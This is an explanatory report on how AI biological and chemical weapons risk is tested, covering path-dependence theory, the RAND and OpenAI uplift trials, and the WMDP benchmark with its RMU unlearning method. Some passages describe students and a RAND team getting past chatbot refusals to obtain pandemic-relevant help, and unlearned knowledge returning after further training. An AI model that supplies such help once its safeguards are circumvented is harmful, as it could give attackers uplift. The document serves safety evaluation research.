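# Path dependence and lock-in in how AI biological and chemical weapons risk is measured

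## What is being measured and what lock-in would mean

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain laboratory methods, work out why an experiment failed and summarise scientific literature. Those abilities could also help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and since 2023 AI companies and governments have tested models for that danger. Nobody can run the most direct test, which would be to let people try to build a weapon with a model's help and count the successes. Testers therefore rely on proxies, which measure something safe to publish or try instead of the dangerous ability itself.

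The easiest proxy to run is the public question set, a published collection of mostly multiple-choice questions with fixed answers that a computer grades. An early example is the 2024 Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a standard test given to many models. Because such sets came early and are easy to run, they may have shaped the tests and rules that followed. Economists call such a process path dependence, in which early choices shape later ones because each adoption makes the next more attractive.

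### The danger in question

One fear is that AI will help novices make known biological or chemical weapons, and another is that it will help experts make new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for deciding when a model needs extra safeguards, sets a capability threshold for each, a level of dangerous ability at which the company has said it will act. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices, people with a basic technical background, meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological agent without a human. OpenAI associates the novice case with more frequent attacks of familiar kinds,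 and the expert case with a new agent that could kill millions. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also has a separate threshold for new weapons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it revised in May 2026.

The two fears call for different evidence. To learn whether a model turns a novice into a competent amateur, a tester needs novices or a good stand-in for them. A trial with novices gives little evidence about whether the same model would speed up a trained virologist. In both cases, someone must still do physical work to turn a model's answer into a weapon. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one. Chemistry gets less attention than biology. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because it thinks biological threats could be more severe, and it uses the results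 as its indicators for both.

### Four ways of testing

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, sorts biological safety tests by method into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. This report treats secret tests as a fourth kind, even though they can use any of these methods, because secrecy matters to its analysis.

- A public question set takes a model and a fixed list of questions, and yields the percentage the model answers correctly.
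- Expert red-teaming takes a model and a group of specialists who press it for dangerous help, and yields their judgement of what they got.
- An uplift trial takes people with the model and people with only the internet, and yields the difference in how well they do, either on paper (a written-task trial) or at the laboratory bench (a wet-lab trial).
- A closed evaluation takes questions or tasks that the tester keeps from the public, and yields a result that outsiders often cannot see and can rarely check.

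In practice, these kinds of measurement overlap. A closed evaluation may be just an unpublished question set. Uplift trials also vary in what they compare. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small written-task trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus. Reflection wanted to know whether its model helped more than Kimi K3, a rival model, so it used Kimi K3 as the baseline instead of the internet. The result was not statistically significant, and Reflection treated it as one input among several.

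Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that a question set is much more informative when a model fails it than when a model passes. A model that fails probably adds little danger, but one that passes might or might not help an amateur, because the questions leave out most of what makes the real task hard. Question sets are therefore most useful while models still do badly on them. One thing they leave out is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to put into words, including manual and visual skills. Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate the importance of manual skill, but they agree that only physical trials are likely to settle the point.

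### Keyboards and increasing returns

The standard example of path dependence is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why keyboards still use a layout from the 1870s. Christopher Sholes had spent six years rearranging his typewriter's keys to stop the metal typebars from jamming, and Remington took over its manufacture in 1873. Only about 5,000 QWERTY machines existed in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rivals soon built typewriters with no typebars to jam, and some used a layout whose home row had ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of those machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

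David's explanation centres on touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which its teachers adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. He identifies three conditions. Typists and machines had to match, so the value of each depended on how many of the other there were (technical interrelatedness). The whole system became cheaper to use as more people joined it (economies of scale). Retraining typists was expensive but changing a machine's keys was cheap, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists (quasi-irreversible investment). David compares the process to drawing balls from an urn and returning each with another of the same colour. In a version with strong enough reinforcement, one colour's share eventually approaches 100%, and the early draws have the most influence over which colour that is.

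Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, stated the idea in general terms. Most goods cost more to supply as demand grows, which limits any one product's lead. Many technologies instead show increasing returns, meaning that wider use improves them or makes them more useful to the next user, so a lead tends to grow. Arthur imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may choose either side of the road. Chance events, such as a dog running into the road, give one side a lead, and soon everybody drives on that side. The winning side need not be the better one, nobody could have predicted which side would win, and small inducements to individual drivers will not reverse the outcome. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, gave the published version of the theory, in which an economy can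 become locked in to a technology "that is not necessarily efficient".

Measures of AI models share some of these properties. If only one company uses a test, readers have nothing to compare its score with, and each additional company that reports the test gives them another comparison. Ho and Berg regard benchmarks as the only kind of test whose results are easy to compare numerically across companies and over time. But according to *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025), a study of how benchmarks spread, developers tend to optimise for whatever a shared benchmark covers, and other abilities may get less attention. Chance also plays a part. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, reports that a benchmark can become a standard simply because a model reported with it became popular, whatever the benchmark's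 makers intended.

### A small example

Suppose there are two measures of weapons risk. Measure A is worth 5 points to a company, plus 1 for each earlier adopter. Measure B is a better test, worth 8 points plus 1 for each earlier adopter. If both were available from the start, the first company would choose B and the rest would follow. But if A came out first and four companies adopted it before B existed, the fifth company would get 5 + 4 = 9 from A and 8 + 0 = 8 from B, so it would choose A. That would raise the value of A to 10 for the sixth company, and every later company would choose A too.

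If a measure becomes more valuable to its existing users as others join, which is the natural reading for a shared yardstick, then ten companies that all use A get 5 + 9 = 14 points each. If they all used B, they would each get 8 + 9 = 17, which is 3 more. But a company that switched alone would drop from 14 to 8. Seven switching together would break even, and it takes eight to gain. This is lock-in, where a measure stays in use because switching is hard, even though a better one exists.

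The example needs a head start for A. *Path Dependence*, Puffert's survey of the debate, describes Arthur's own illustration, which doesn't need one. In it, the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from the inferior technology and would get only 4 from its rival. The rival would pull ahead only after many adoptions, reaching 31 against 19 after ninety. Adopters who consider only their own payoff never find that out.

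### When is lock-in a mistake?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed both the keyboard story and the theory. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to the Dvorak layout, which David had treated as clearly better. By Puffert's account, they showed that the experiments behind Dvorak's reputation were dubious and cited studies that put its advantage at two to six percent at most. Puffert also notes that they never answered David's point about who taught touch typing. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) concludes that the layout was close to the best available solution to a serious but temporary problem its designers faced in 1873. The layout stayed in use after that problem had passed.

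Five years after the keyboard paper, Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separated three claims that they thought others had confused. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice persists but does no harm. If B had also been worth only 5 points, the four early companies would have settled which measure everybody used, and nobody would have lost by it. In second-degree path dependence, people regret an outcome they could not have foreseen. The four companies chose A when there was no B, and if moving now takes more than 3 points from each user, staying with A is still correct. Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error, in which people fail to take a feasible route to something better that exists now or existed at the time. If moving takes 1 point from each company, and ten companies know that B is better but stay with A because nobody organises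 the move, each forgoes a net 2 points.

Liebowitz and Margolis think the avoidable kind is rare, because anyone who sees the better option has a reason to act. Users can agree to switch together, and an owner of the better product can pay early customers to take it and recover the money later. In the example, B's owner would have to pay the fifth company 1 point to offset A's lead and the sixth a tiny amount to break a tie. Later companies would then choose B without being paid. The payments needed rise steeply the longer the owner waits.

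| Companies already using A | Worth of A to a newcomer | Worth of B to a newcomer | Total payments needed to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 7 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 | 28 |

Puffert replies that defenders of path dependence mostly have the unforeseeable kind in mind. People commit before they can know which option will turn out better, and an outcome that nobody can now easily undo may still have arisen by accident. The reply seems right about what makes path dependence interesting, but the stricter test still matters for assigning blame or proposing a remedy. The published question sets are free, and it is hard to see who would profit from subsidising a better measure in the way a manufacturer might. Coordination among the companies is easier to imagine, because there are few of them and they already have a common forum.

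### Two claims about weapons tests

Applied to AI, the theory yields a claim about crowding out and a claim about lock-in. The first is that cheap question sets displaced wet-lab trials, expert red-teaming and closed evaluations. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) raises a related concern. It finds that safety testing emphasises static benchmarks, outside annotation and red-teaming, and calls for researchers to measure uplift instead. Because it counts red-teaming among the methods already emphasised, its criticism does not fit neatly with the claim that cheap tests displaced costly ones.

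If crowding out happened, costly testing should have shrunk or stopped growing after the question sets arrived in 2024. The keyboard analogy is weak here because adopting one of Arthur's technologies tends to displace another, whereas a company can use both question sets and red teams. Question sets would have to displace costly tests by taking up budget or staff time, or by making people feel that the matter is already covered. Growth in costly testing would therefore be strong evidence against crowding out, although testing might have grown faster without the question sets.

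The lock-in claim is that early adoption fixed a narrow view of the risk, in which danger means the ability to answer questions. If this is right, users would keep a measure after it has stopped informing them, especially after saturation, when models score so high that the test no longer tells them apart. Rules would also name question-answering or presuppose it. Checking these predictions requires distinguishing a particular test from its format, and a rule's wording from how people apply it. Companies that replace one question set with a harder one have abandoned a particular test but kept the format. Similarly, a rule can define danger as real help to a novice while the people applying it look mostly at quiz scores. OpenAI's "High" threshold mentions no score, but OpenAI also sets "indicative thresholds" in advance on automated tests, and if a model stays below them, OpenAI's safety advisers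 may recommend no further action.

Other explanations, such as cost, could account for much the same pattern without path dependence. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, describes uplift studies as expensive, slow and ethically constrained. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reports that the Forum and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, jointly funded one large wet-lab study. If cost is the whole explanation, laboratory trials would have been scarce even if nobody had published a question set.

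Secrecy could also make question sets dominate the published record, even if companies were doing extensive testing in private. Companies have reason to withhold details that might help an attacker, though Ho and Berg doubt that this accounts for everything the companies leave out. The last rival explanation is the speed of releases. OpenAI says it relies on automated tests that it can run on every covered model because launches have become more frequent. It checks those tests with "deep dives", which include expert red-teaming and wet-lab studies. If a trial takes longer than the release cycle, the developer will have replaced the model by the time the results are ready.

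## Private expert tests and planning trials, 2023 to early 2024

Little costly testing was done before WMDP appeared in 2024, which matters for judging whether public question sets crowded out such tests. In 2023 a few specialists and students tried to get dangerous help from chatbots and reported their impressions. In January 2024 two organisations published trials that compared people using a model with people using only the internet, and both trials assessed only written answers.

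### Probing without a comparison group

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it invited experts on weapons of mass destruction to try early versions. Lauren Kahn, one of those testers, found the model's detailed, procedural answers "a little bit novel" but not alarming, as she described in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023). Nobody had rigorously compared GPT-4 with other ways of finding the same information.

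That June, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023) described a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students and instructors without a scientific background formed three groups of three or four and had an hour to find out whether chatbots, including GPT-4, would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Across the groups, the chatbots named four viruses that specialists already regard as pandemic threats, pointed to published laboratory methods, and advised on obtaining materials. Two groups used known tricks to get past occasional refusals, and the third met no refusals.

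Soice and colleagues concluded that language models will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible once scientists credibly identify them. An hour of conversation with chatbots is too little evidence for that conclusion. No group worked with search engines alone, so the exercise could not separate what the chatbots added from what the web already offered. The paper relies on what the groups reported at the end of the hour, and nobody attempted any laboratory work. Soice and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits, calling the work "a qualitative classroom exercise" and conceding that chatbots could not yet walk a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. They published anyway because the results worried them and because they thought the viruses within a non-expert's reach were unlikely to cause a pandemic even if someone released one.

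Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a more serious effort in much less detail. Over six months, the company and leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours probing its model through a secure interface without the usual monitoring. They found that the model sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, rarely in most of the areas they studied but more often in others. Anthropic thought that a model without safeguards could already speed up misuse compared with the internet alone. It called the effect "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and worried that serious risk might be two or three years away. It published no scores and listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run, so its view of what the model added probably rested largely on the experts' judgement.

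One of Anthropic's stated aims was to turn the experts' knowledge into automated tests that it could repeat at scale. This interest in automation came before the public question sets. A later shift towards automated testing would therefore not by itself show that those sets had caused the change.

### Two trials with an internet-only group

The first controlled result came from RAND, an American research organisation. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) recruited 45 researchers from RAND and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and put them in fifteen teams of three. The teams played malicious groups planning a biological attack in four scenarios, one involving a doomsday cult and another a private military company. The main comparison used twelve teams, three in each scenario. One of the three had only the internet,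 one also had a model that RAND called LLM A, and one also had LLM B. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks on a written plan.

Eight judges scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility. They then met for two days to argue over the highest and lowest marks, and scored each plan again. RAND combined the two kinds of score into a viability score by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. This gives uneven plans a lower score, because an attack needs both the biology and the operations to work. A plan with 3 for biology and 3 for operations gets 3, while a plan with 5 and 1 gets about 2.2, although both have an ordinary average of 3.

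Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. No plan came close to a satisfactory score. Judging by the chat logs, the models may have helped so little partly because LLM A refused many detailed questions and its users went back to searching the web. To that extent, the trial tested the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge.

RAND also ran three extra teams on one scenario, all with access to a model. Two had operational experience but little background in biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was made up of people skilled at getting past a model's safeguards, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen. Only four judges scored its plan, and they skipped the discussion stage, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attributed the team's success mainly to careful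 reading of the scientific literature. They concluded that the make-up of a team seemed to matter more than access to a model. With only four teams in the internet-only group, differences between teams could therefore have obscured the model's effect.

RAND announced the result on 25 January in a newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) followed six days later. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It gave everyone internet access, and gave a random half of each group GPT-4 as well. Participants completed five written tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. Sessions lasted up to five hours, and the typical participant finished in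 about three.

OpenAI used five measures: accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and how hard participants found the task. Specialists graded the first three on a ten-point scale without knowing which answers came from people using the model. Participants who missed an early step got no accuracy credit for more advanced ones. The only sizeable differences between people with and without the model were in accuracy and completeness.

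| Trial and group | With a model / without | Measure | Average change with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, main comparison | 8 teams / 4 teams | Viability, 1 to 9 | −0.22 |
| OpenAI, experts | 25 people / 25 people | Accuracy, 1 to 10 | +0.88 |
| OpenAI, experts | 25 people / 25 people | Completeness, 1 to 10 | +0.82 |
| OpenAI, students | 25 people / 25 people | Accuracy, 1 to 10 | +0.25 |
| OpenAI, students | 25 people / 25 people | Completeness, 1 to 10 | +0.41 |

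The larger gains for experts than for students in the table could come from the version of GPT-4 they used as easily as from their training. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary one and spent time trying to get around its refusals. The gains in completeness are also hard to interpret, because people with a model tended to submit longer answers, and people searching the web may not write down every detail they find.

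Shortly before WMDP came out, OpenAI argued publicly that a full test of access to information needed human participants. It explained that a malicious user would rephrase questions, correct the model's mistakes and follow up, and that an automated benchmark with fixed questions and answers captures none of this.

### What a null result in a small trial can show

Neither trial found a statistically significant difference. For RAND's main comparison the p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64% of the time. This result does not show that the models made no difference.

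RAND's published scores imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better, which is more informative than the p-value. The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that the models of summer 2023 turned hopeless plans into workable ones, which would have meant a rise of several points, but it cannot exclude a modest improvement. Mouton and colleagues said their sample could detect a change of about 1.0 point, which overstates the trial's sensitivity. An observed gap of that size would just reach significance, so the trial would detect a true effect of one point only about half the time.

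They estimated that detecting a difference as small as 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. That would mean 120 teams, or 360 people, working up to 28,800 hours in total.

RAND claimed more in public than its statistics supported. Its report says that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", yet its first key finding is that attack planning was beyond what the models could assist with. Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted an even stronger statement, that language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack by a non-state actor. He thought this was an overstatement because RAND had tested only the writing of plans. In RAND's defence, its researchers also read the chat logs and found nothing that gave the teams with models a meaningful advantage. That supports the conclusion independently of the scores, though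 it depends on the researchers' judgement.

OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects. It also noted that nobody knew how much uplift would be dangerous, a problem a bigger sample would not solve. A half-point gain on a written task might make no difference in the laboratory, or might matter a great deal to the rare person already close to succeeding. Walsh added that average scores do not show why plans fail. Two plans can get the same low score for different mistakes, and knowing which mistakes a model helps people avoid would be useful for prevention.

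### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

OpenAI summarized its finding as "at most a mild uplift", and much of the press took this as reassurance. Some coverage was more suspicious. Semafor's *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* relayed a comment from Gizmodo that OpenAI, under pressure from policymakers, wanted to ease concerns about its models. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, made the most detailed criticism, arguing that OpenAI had used the wrong statistics.

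He objected mainly to the Bonferroni correction. By convention, researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time. Five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants make fifty possible comparisons, and about two or three of them would look significant by chance even if there were no real effects. The Bonferroni correction guards against these false alarms by dividing the 5 percent by the number of tests, so each of fifty tests would have to meet a threshold of 0.1 percent. OpenAI applied a correction of this kind and found no significant differences. It disclosed in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, without the correction.

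Marcus thought that footnote contained the real result. He argued that the correction protects against searching data for any pattern that turns up. This study needed only one test, in his view, because it had an obvious question from the start, which was whether a model makes people more accurate. He also complained that 25 people per group was too few, that no study can prove the absence of an effect, and that the work had not been peer reviewed.

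Marcus seems to be right on the central point. A correction for dozens of comparisons is poorly suited to a single question, and it makes a real effect easier to miss, which in a safety test is worse than a false alarm. But OpenAI's post presents five outcomes without naming one as primary, and choosing total accuracy after seeing the results is a milder form of the search for significant results that the correction guards against. OpenAI's tests were also one-sided, which makes an improvement easier to call significant. The better solution is to name a single test in advance, as Marcus asked for in a larger follow-up.

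Some of his other arguments are weaker. He noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with the model than without it, and compared this to five coin tosses all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But coin tosses are independent, and the same people did all five tasks. If the stronger experts happened to be in the group with GPT-4, all five results would tend to favour the model. He also pointed out that on one task, four of 25 experts reached that score with the model, against one of 25 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about one time in six.

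The closest OpenAI came to a reply was in its original post, which said that standard statistical methods aim to avoid false positives, whereas a false negative may do far more harm when testing for danger. The post also said that, regardless of statistical significance, the research version of GPT-4 might well improve experts' access to information about biological threats. Marcus and OpenAI therefore disagreed less about the data than the headlines suggested. The trial gave suggestive evidence that an unrestricted GPT-4 helped experts somewhat with written tasks, but it was too small to measure how much.

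### Why the details stayed private

OpenAI published one example task and withheld the rest, along with the grading rubric, because together they would show what a person needs to know at each stage. It based each task on a different biological agent so that nobody could combine the answers. Participants had to be US citizens or permanent residents, pass a criminal background check and sign a confidentiality agreement. The experts worked at a secure site without their phones.

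OpenAI was concerned about what participants would learn, as well as about the documents. Each repeat of the trial would teach a new group more about making biological threats, and trials by other developers would add to their number. OpenAI gave this as one reason for keeping the sample small, alongside cost and time. Concern about spreading dangerous knowledge therefore contributed to both the secrecy and the weak statistics. Walsh reported that OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour, which comes to $25,000 for fifty people over a five-hour session. That figure excludes the students, the software, the security and the specialists who wrote and graded the tasks. Neither organisation attempted laboratory work, and no public question set on weapons knowledge yet existed that could have discouraged them.

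Anthropic called the details of its findings "highly sensitive" and briefed governments and other laboratories instead of publishing them. Mouton and colleagues published their scores but did not name the models, saying that individual examples might give a false impression of how risky a particular model was.

Some of the objections to secrecy came from the same people. Mouton and colleagues wrote that much of the expertise for assessing these threats was inside the companies, which made the threats hard for the public to judge. Anthropic wanted impartial third parties to run national security tests. Soice and colleagues wanted outside specialists to examine every new model larger than GPT-3 before its release. Walsh pointed out that companies have an apparent conflict of interest when they fund their own studies, but independent researchers may not get access to unreleased or unrestricted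 models.

Outsiders could not repeat the tests. OpenAI released raw data and described its analysis, so critics could dispute the statistics, but they could not check whether the tasks were fair or give the same tasks to people using the next model. Even careful readers could misunderstand the tests, as when Walsh criticised OpenAI for using a single threat scenario, although OpenAI describes five tasks involving different processes and agents.

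Outsiders also could not compare companies. Experts with GPT-4 did somewhat better in OpenAI's trial, while teams with a model did slightly worse in RAND's. OpenAI suggested several possible reasons, including its use of a model without refusals, a larger sample, different scoring, and individuals instead of teams. Nobody else could change one of these at a time to see which mattered, because RAND's models were anonymous and OpenAI's tasks were hidden. Mouton and colleagues warned that too much standardisation produces "brittle solutions" to a short list of expected threats, and they wanted red teams to keep inventing new ones. But a test that changes with the people running it is hard to compare between companies, even if everything about it is public.

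People working on remedies perhaps lost the most. Anthropic reported that simple changes to training meaningfully reduced harmful answers and that filters made dangerous information harder to extract, but it gave no figures for comparison with other methods. Soice and colleagues proposed leaving certain papers out of the data that developers use to train models. They guessed that removing less than 1 percent of the articles in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all of the risk. To test such an idea, a university group would need a way to measure a model's dangerous knowledge repeatedly, before and after the change, without a security clearance or a panel of virologists. WMDP was partly an attempt to provide one.

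## The first public multiple-choice measure of weapons knowledge, 2024

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research group in San Francisco, and its partners released WMDP, a multiple-choice test, on 5 March 2024, five weeks after OpenAI published its planning trial. The test now has 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, each with four possible answers. Anyone can download it and score a model without recruiting experts or participants.

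*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presented its public multiple-choice test as a response to the private tests that companies and governments were already designing. Those tests covered only a few specific routes to a weapon, so a model that failed them might still help with a route they didn't cover. Outside researchers also couldn't use them.

### Building the set

CAIS worked with Scale AI, which supplies training data for AI models, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and academics at the University of California, Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere. They began with threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an attacker gets from an idea to an attack and where a chatbot might help. In biology, the attacker chooses a threat, repeats a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning, and then releases the агent. In chemistry, the steps run from obtaining materials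 to using the weapon, and in computer security they follow the four stages of a cyberattack.

Academics and technical consultants then wrote questions that an attacker might face along the way. They could not ask directly about the most dangerous points, because publishing the questions and answers would reveal the information. Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels: ordinary textbook material, specialist knowledge closely related to weapons, and instructions for making the weapon itself. WMDP covers the middle level, and its writers used three kinds of question to approximate the most dangerous level.

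- A precursor is something people learn on the way to the dangerous knowledge. Published research on enhancing existing pathogens, for example, is a precursor to developing new ones.
- A neighbour belongs to the same topic as the dangerous knowledge. Questions on a single topic in chemistry can vary widely in how hazardous they are, and the writers chose some near the boundary of what they could publish.
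- A component is one part of a weapon that needs several. A cyberweapon needs a way to spread, a trigger and a payload, and a question can deal with one of them alone.

At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of each question. The builders immediately dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. For biology and chemistry, where most of the concern lay, two more experts judged whether each question was too sensitive to publish. The builders also took outside legal advice on whether publication complied with US export controls, which cover technical information as well as goods.

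All this cost more than $200,000, or about $55 for each question in the present set. OpenAI would have paid its fifty experts far less, about $25,000 at the rate Walsh reported. But running a trial means paying people again for every new model, whereas WMDP had to be paid for only once and was then free for everyone else to use.

WMDP's four-option format was also familiar from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models that Dan Hendrycks, one of WMDP's two senior advisers, had introduced with colleagues in 2020. Li and colleagues ran both tests with the same free software, so a laboratory that already reported MMLU scores could add WMDP with little extra work. David called a similar fit between typists and typewriters technical interrelatedness. Habits that the field had formed for purposes other than weapons testing therefore partly explain WMDP's format.

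### Why there are two published sizes

The Center for AI Safety's web page announcing the set, *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives its size as 4,157 questions, while the current version of the paper gives 3,668. The figures differ because the builders revised the set on 23 April 2024, seven weeks after its release, which cut it by 489 questions, or about 12 percent. According to the project's notes, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, they fixed formatting faults and removed some computer-security questions that were too long and some biology questions that had too little potential for misuse. They thanked people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI for help with the biology removals.

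| Subject | Questions after the revision | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 35% |
| Chemistry | 408 | 11% |
| Computer security | 1,987 | 54% |

More than half of the benchmark's questions are about hacking and none are about nuclear weapons, although it is named after weapons of mass destruction. An average over the whole set would depend more on the hacking questions than on the biology and chemistry questions combined, so only the separate scores are useful for judging biological or chemical risk.

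The revision seems to have made little difference to those scores. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, got 65.5 percent of the biology questions right in the paper's earlier results and 63.7 percent in the later ones. The acknowledgement in the notes is more informative, because it shows that staff at two leading AI companies had examined individual questions within weeks of the release. CAIS's *WMDP Benchmark*, the download page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, dates the last change to the questions to 27 April 2024. Keeping the questions fixed lets people compare a score from 2024 with one from 2026, but models can improve until the questions are too easy for them.

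### A test for removing knowledge

WMDP was also designed to test unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. Companies mostly train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model that refuses still has the knowledge, and users keep finding tricks to extract it. If unlearning worked, these tricks would fail because the model would no longer have the knowledge.

Li and colleagues supplied a method of their own, called RMU, along with the questions. It trains the model on two kinds of text, one dangerous and one ordinary. For biology, the dangerous text consists of research papers that the question-writers had drawn on, and the ordinary text comes from Wikipedia. When the model reads the dangerous text, training pushes its internal signals towards a fixed random pattern, which the later layers of the model cannot interpret. When it reads the ordinary text,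 training penalises any departure from the signals the original model produced. The method minimises the sum of the two penalties:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

A larger α protects more of the model's general ability, at the risk of removing less of the dangerous knowledge. The method never trains on the WMDP questions, so a lower score should reflect lost knowledge of the subject and not just of the listed answers. On Yi-34B, a larger open model, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 75.3 to 30.7 percent, while accuracy on MMLU fell only from 72.6 to 70.6 percent. But the treated models also lost much of their knowledge of introductory virology.

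The public questions gave university groups the repeatable measure that Soice and colleagues had lacked for their proposal to filter training data. Their intended use in testing unlearning also influenced what they cover. Li and colleagues favoured knowledge that mainly serves attackers, because an unlearning method that lowered scores on biosafety questions would be deleting knowledge that protects people. They included some biology topics partly because they saw little value in wide public access to them. These are sensible reasons for choosing what to delete, but they do not identify the knowledge that a would-be attacker most lacks. Someone designing a test only to measure danger would start with the steps at which attackers tend to fail, whether or not that knowledge could be cleanly removed from a model. Chemistry is a partial exception, because Li and colleagues used those questions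 only for measurement. They doubted that unlearning chemistry was worth the damage to a model's other abilities.

### What a low or high score supports

Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. Ho and Berg made the same point about question sets in general a year later.

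A low score is reassuring only if it comes from ignorance and not from reluctance to answer. WMDP's scoring handles this fairly well, because the software records whichever of the four letters the model rates most probable, even if the model would refuse in conversation. To look for hidden knowledge, Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal signals of models that had undergone unlearning, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. But when they trained one such model further on computer-security text, its score recovered. A low score is therefore weak reassurance about a model whose developer lets anyone download and retrain it.

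The rule also assumes that a model which does badly on the published questions would do badly on the unpublished ones. Li and colleagues tested this with 122 biology questions that their review had removed as too sensitive. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the published questions, both before and after unlearning. They concluded that models with lower scores are "less capable for malicious use", but the result supports a narrower claim, that a model's knowledge of publishable facts tracked its knowledge of somewhat more sensitive ones. The experiment involved one small model in two states, and the withheld items were multiple-choice questions from the same project.

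A public question set cannot measure the most dangerous knowledge directly, because reviewers remove any question they think would help an attacker. Li and colleagues wrote that some of their biology topics consist mainly of things a low-skilled person can readily find online, and that they left other areas out. This filtering makes the set safer to publish but less informative about dangerous knowledge. The score is only correlated with that knowledge, and developers can weaken the correlation unintentionally. If a company removes the published topics from its training data, the score will drop whether or not the model has lost anything an attacker would need.

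Another objection is that equipment and materials are the obstacle, rather than knowledge. Li and colleagues replied that automation and outsourced laboratory services may lower those barriers, and that some knowledge helps people get around them. They added that knowledge of a more dangerous agent raises the expected harm even if the other obstacles remain. These are good reasons to measure knowledge, though they depend on forecasts about laboratories that multiple-choice questions cannot test.

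### What 90 percent means

With four options, a model that knows nothing will get about 25 percent right by guessing. Suppose a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest. Its raw score s is then

s = k + (1 − k) × 0.25

and solving for k gives

k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

A raw score of 90 percent therefore corresponds to (0.90 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 87 percent, after correcting for guessing. On the 1,273 biology questions, this is equivalent to answering about 1,103 from knowledge and guessing at the other 170, with about 42 of those guesses correct. The correction is small near the top of the scale but considerably larger at lower scores.

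| Model and subject | Raw score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, biology | 81.6% | 75% |
| GPT-4, chemistry | 59.7% | 46% |
| GPT-4, computer security | 51.8% | 36% |
| Zephyr-7B, biology, before unlearning | 63.7% | 52% |
| Zephyr-7B, biology, after unlearning | 31.2% | 8% |

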